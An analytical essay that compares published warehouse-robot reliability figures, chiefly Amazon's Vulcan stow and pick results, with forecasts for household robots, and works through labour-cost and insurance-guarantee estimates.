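Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability in warehouse picking is over 99%, and possibly 99.9%. Their main example is Vulcan, an Amazon robot that puts goods into fabric shelves and takes them out. It works in an area without people, and they write that it calls a person to help in the rare cases where it can't handle an item.

Amazon's own engineers published lower numbers. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100,000 attempts to put an item on a shelf, each checked by a person.

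| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.86% |
| Item not stowed, but still safely in the gripper | 9.31% |
| Item dropped on the floor | 3.77% |
| Other defect, such as an item sticking out | 0.82% |
| Item damaged | 0.24% |

Vulcan's reliability is about 86% if only a correct stow counts as success, 95% if harmless failures also count as successes, and 99.8% if only damage counts as failure. The interviewed roboticists may have been using the last definition or thinking of other robots. Hudson and colleagues report that harmless failures and dropped items often have the same causes, but that before a drop, the robot doesn't detect that the item has no room or isn't fully inserted. They conclude that further growth depends disproportionately on reducing defects, because a harmless failure wastes only time.

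Calls for help aren't rare either, even for Amazon's Vulcan, a robot that Epoch rates as ready for production. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes the version that takes goods out of storage. In early 2025, that version succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9%, according to a Chinese news report, Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). But it also passed about 19.4% of requests to people because it could not plan a way to reach the item. Counting those, it fulfilled about 71.5% of 6,561 requests, according to BTW Media. Vulcan may have improved since then.

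The warehouse also keeps many difficult cases away from the robot. A person inspects each item before stowing and keeps out liquids, and Amazon says Vulcan can handle about 75% of the types of items the company stores. New products keep arriving, but the shelves and the robot's station stay the same. In a home, no one removes the awkward objects before the robot starts.

### Evidence since February

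Later results support Epoch's ranking, though progress on transfer has been faster than its ratings might suggest. The clearest advance is Figure's tests in 30 unfamiliar homes, published in September. Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that two start-ups, Generalist and Skild AI, announced models that they say can learn a new task from a single demonstration, but learning a task is different from doing it reliably in many homes. Generalist's chief executive considers changes of background basically solved for its robots, but says other changes are still difficult, such as a backpack with buckles instead of a zip.

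Robots at work still need a lot of preparation. The newsletter's author visited a pharmaceutical warehouse in China where Galbot had to train its robot on every new item, though the company said this took only five minutes. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), a team first trained a robot to pack bags in a Siemens laboratory. The team left out two steps that people normally perform, shaking the bag and curling it to fit, because they were hard to demonstrate by remote control or hard for the policy to reproduce. After installing a similar robot cell on the factory floor, the team still needed further rounds of data collection and training. In BMW's ten-month pilot, a Figure humanoid moved more than 90,000 metal parts, but the factory added safety barriers and partitions, according to Market Business News.

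Amazon's expansion has also been gradual. By June 2025, its trial in Spokane had grown from 6 Vulcan robots to 30 (Leonida, 2025, *Amazon's Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment*). In October 2026, Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) still listed only Spokane and Hamburg as Vulcan sites, with wider use planned for 2027. Amazon has more than a million robots, but most carry things, and only a few thousand are arms that handle goods or packages, according to Huxiu. However, the company expects to more than double its number of arms in 2026.

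### What each forecast is about

A forecast can be about a demonstration, an average success rate, a service with human helpers, or a service without them. Each can come true years before the next.

| Quantity | What would make the forecast true | A dated example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One success, perhaps after many attempts | A robot that assembles copies of itself in under two years |
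| Average success rate | A measured rate in places that supplied no training data | 90% general-purpose reliability by the end of 2026 |
| Supervised service | Customers pay for work that people oversee | 1,000 home cleanings a week by 2027 |
| Unsupervised service | Robots work without helpers, and someone accepts responsibility for the failure rate | No more remote technicians by about 2028 or 2029 |

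Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, predicted the self-assembling robot in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Rintamaki wrote in *The One Nine Thesis* that robots could reach 90% at human speed, but conceded that tests for measuring this were still primitive. Figure's 56% on three household tasks in September 2026 was well short of that level.

Both service forecasts come from Alexander Koch, head of Tau Robotics, which rents out cleaning robots in San Francisco for $30 an hour according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, or $60 according to Hindustan Times. Remote technicians supervise the robots, step in when they get stuck, and mostly decide where they should vacuum. Experts in the CBS News report expect it to take at least five or ten years for robots to do household tasks effectively and reliably. That timeline conflicts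 with Koch's plan to phase out the technicians, though his plan for 1,000 cleanings a week can still succeed with their help.

Other optimistic forecasts are harder to check. In March 2025, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, called the arrival of humanoid robots "a few-years-away problem", but he named no task or success rate in the remarks quoted in Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. The Chinese start-up GigaAI has a more specific plan, to sell a wheeled household robot in shops from June 2027 for about $15,000, according to Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers*. The company could do this even if the robot rarely finished a chore.

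Rodney Brooks, a veteran roboticist, wrote in September 2025 that the first profitable deployment of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Because his forecast covers only humanoids, Vulcan, a fixed arm, doesn't count against it, and neither would a profitable household robot that nobody considered humanoid. Tau's robots would count against it if they made a profit, unless Brooks also meant that the robots must work without remote help, which is unclear from his statement.

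Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, points to a shortage of data. He told an interviewer in August 2025 that videos of people don't contain the detailed motions a robot needs, and that recovering three-dimensional movement from flat images is very hard. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* compares the roughly 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text) used to train a large language model with at most about a million recorded episodes in the largest robot datasets. The ratio of 15 million to one exaggerates the gap, because a token may be only part of a word while an episode is a whole attempt at a task. But many episodes come from the same few rooms, so for robots entering new homes the shortage may be worse than the number of episodes suggests.

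The strongest evidence against Goldberg's pessimism is how much pretraining on recordings of human behaviour improved Figure's robots. But this pretraining has not yet made robots as reliable as a household would expect when they work alone.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts about self-driving cars have mostly been too optimistic. Understanding AI reports that in 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was committed to ensuring that his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence. In 2016, Ford announced that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of its rides within five years. None of this happened on time. A decade later, Waymo runs robotaxis in 11 cities, and nobody can buy a fully self-driving car.

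One forecast about demonstrations was too pessimistic. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson listed 15 household-style challenges, such as peeling an orange, that he thought would require advances beyond current methods. Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within three and a half months. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots can do with cameras and simple grippers. But the robot was trained for each task and succeeded only 52% of the time. Holson published harder challenges in January 2026, and about seven months later Understanding AI knew of no announced solutions.

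In these few cases, demonstrations arrived sooner than sceptics expected and services later than companies promised. Journalists tend to remember the most embarrassing forecasts, so the examples can't show how often companies miss their dates. Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in less than ten years. Even a robot already in use may not last. Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, in October 2025, but had stopped using it in operations by February 2026, according to a note now attached to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025).

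### How many people a robot needs

If a robot attempts $r$ tasks an hour, a share $a$ of them leads to an alarm, and each alarm takes a person $t$ hours to resolve, then the number of people needed per robot is

$$h = r\,a\,t.$$

Suppose a household robot attempts four tasks an hour, each alarm takes five minutes of remote help, and a helper costs $20 an hour.

| Tasks with an alarm | Help per robot-hour | Robots per helper | Cost of help per robot-hour |
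|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 minutes | 3 | $6.67 |
| 30% | 6 minutes | 10 | $2.00 |
| 10% | 2 minutes | 30 | $0.67 |
| 1% | 12 seconds | 300 | $0.07 |

A real company would need spare helpers because many alarms can arrive at once, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut. Even so, a robot that stops in 30% of its tasks needs little paid help, and reducing that to 1% would save less than $2 an hour. If the alarm rate doubled in a new city, the company could hire more helpers without first proving an upper limit on that rate.

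Software may take over some of the work of supervising robots. Anthropic tested its AI models as supervisors of robot policies and found that newer models are better at recognising when a proposed action will fail. Their supervision still lowered performance overall, although the strongest models helped on tasks that the policy could not do alone.

The published figures for Vulcan allow a similar estimate. It stowed 224 items an hour in March 2025, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. At its success rate, that takes about 261 attempts, of which about 12.6 end in a defect. If a person needs one minute to fix each defect, each robot requires 0.21 people for repairs. Another person feeds three robots, which adds 0.33. Each robot therefore needs 0.54 people to stow nearly as much as one person would, so each item takes about 41% less labour. If fixing a defect took 2.8 minutes, the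 saving would disappear. At one minute per defect, most of the remaining labour goes into feeding the robots, which a more reliable policy would not reduce.

The formula leaves out failures that trigger no alarm. In the earlier invented example, 2% of tasks failed without the detector noticing, which at four tasks an hour is one every 12.5 hours. These failures add $0.80 to the cost of each hour if they average $10 each, and $40 if they average $500, which is more than the $30 that Tau charges.

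### Whether customers will ask for a guarantee

There is a good argument that guarantees will hardly matter commercially. Amazon uses a robot that fails to stow an item in one attempt out of seven, because most of those failures are harmless and Amazon can pay for the rest. Mistakes with towels and toys cost even less. Amazon also learns the damage rate by operating the robot. The robot damaged 244 items in 100,000 attempts, so the rate in that warehouse is between about 0.21% and 0.27% at 95% confidence, if the attempts are independent. An insurer could set a premium from such a record without any theorem about new environments, and raise it if the record got worse.

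This argument works when failures are frequent enough to measure and cheap enough to pay for, but it is much weaker for rare injuries. Goldberg told CBS News that nobody would want a humanoid robot near a child or a baby, because it is heavy, can fall, and may thrash while getting up. Stanford University places home service and elderly care among the uses with the highest safety requirements, well above factories where robots handle only objects and other machines.

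Suppose an insurer wants evidence, at 95% confidence, that a household robot injures someone in fewer than one task in a million. That takes about three million tasks without an injury. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each doing ten tasks a day, would complete them in a month, but those robots would already be in customers' homes. A pilot fleet of 100 would need more than eight years and would test the robot in only 100 homes.

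Companies can deploy robots sooner by limiting who comes near them. Agility Robotics keeps its humanoids in enclosures away from workers, and 1X, which wants to put its humanoid into homes by the end of 2026, has excluded families with young children from its testing programme, according to Understanding AI. A forecast that household robots will arrive in 2026 could therefore come true without any evidence that they are safe around young children.
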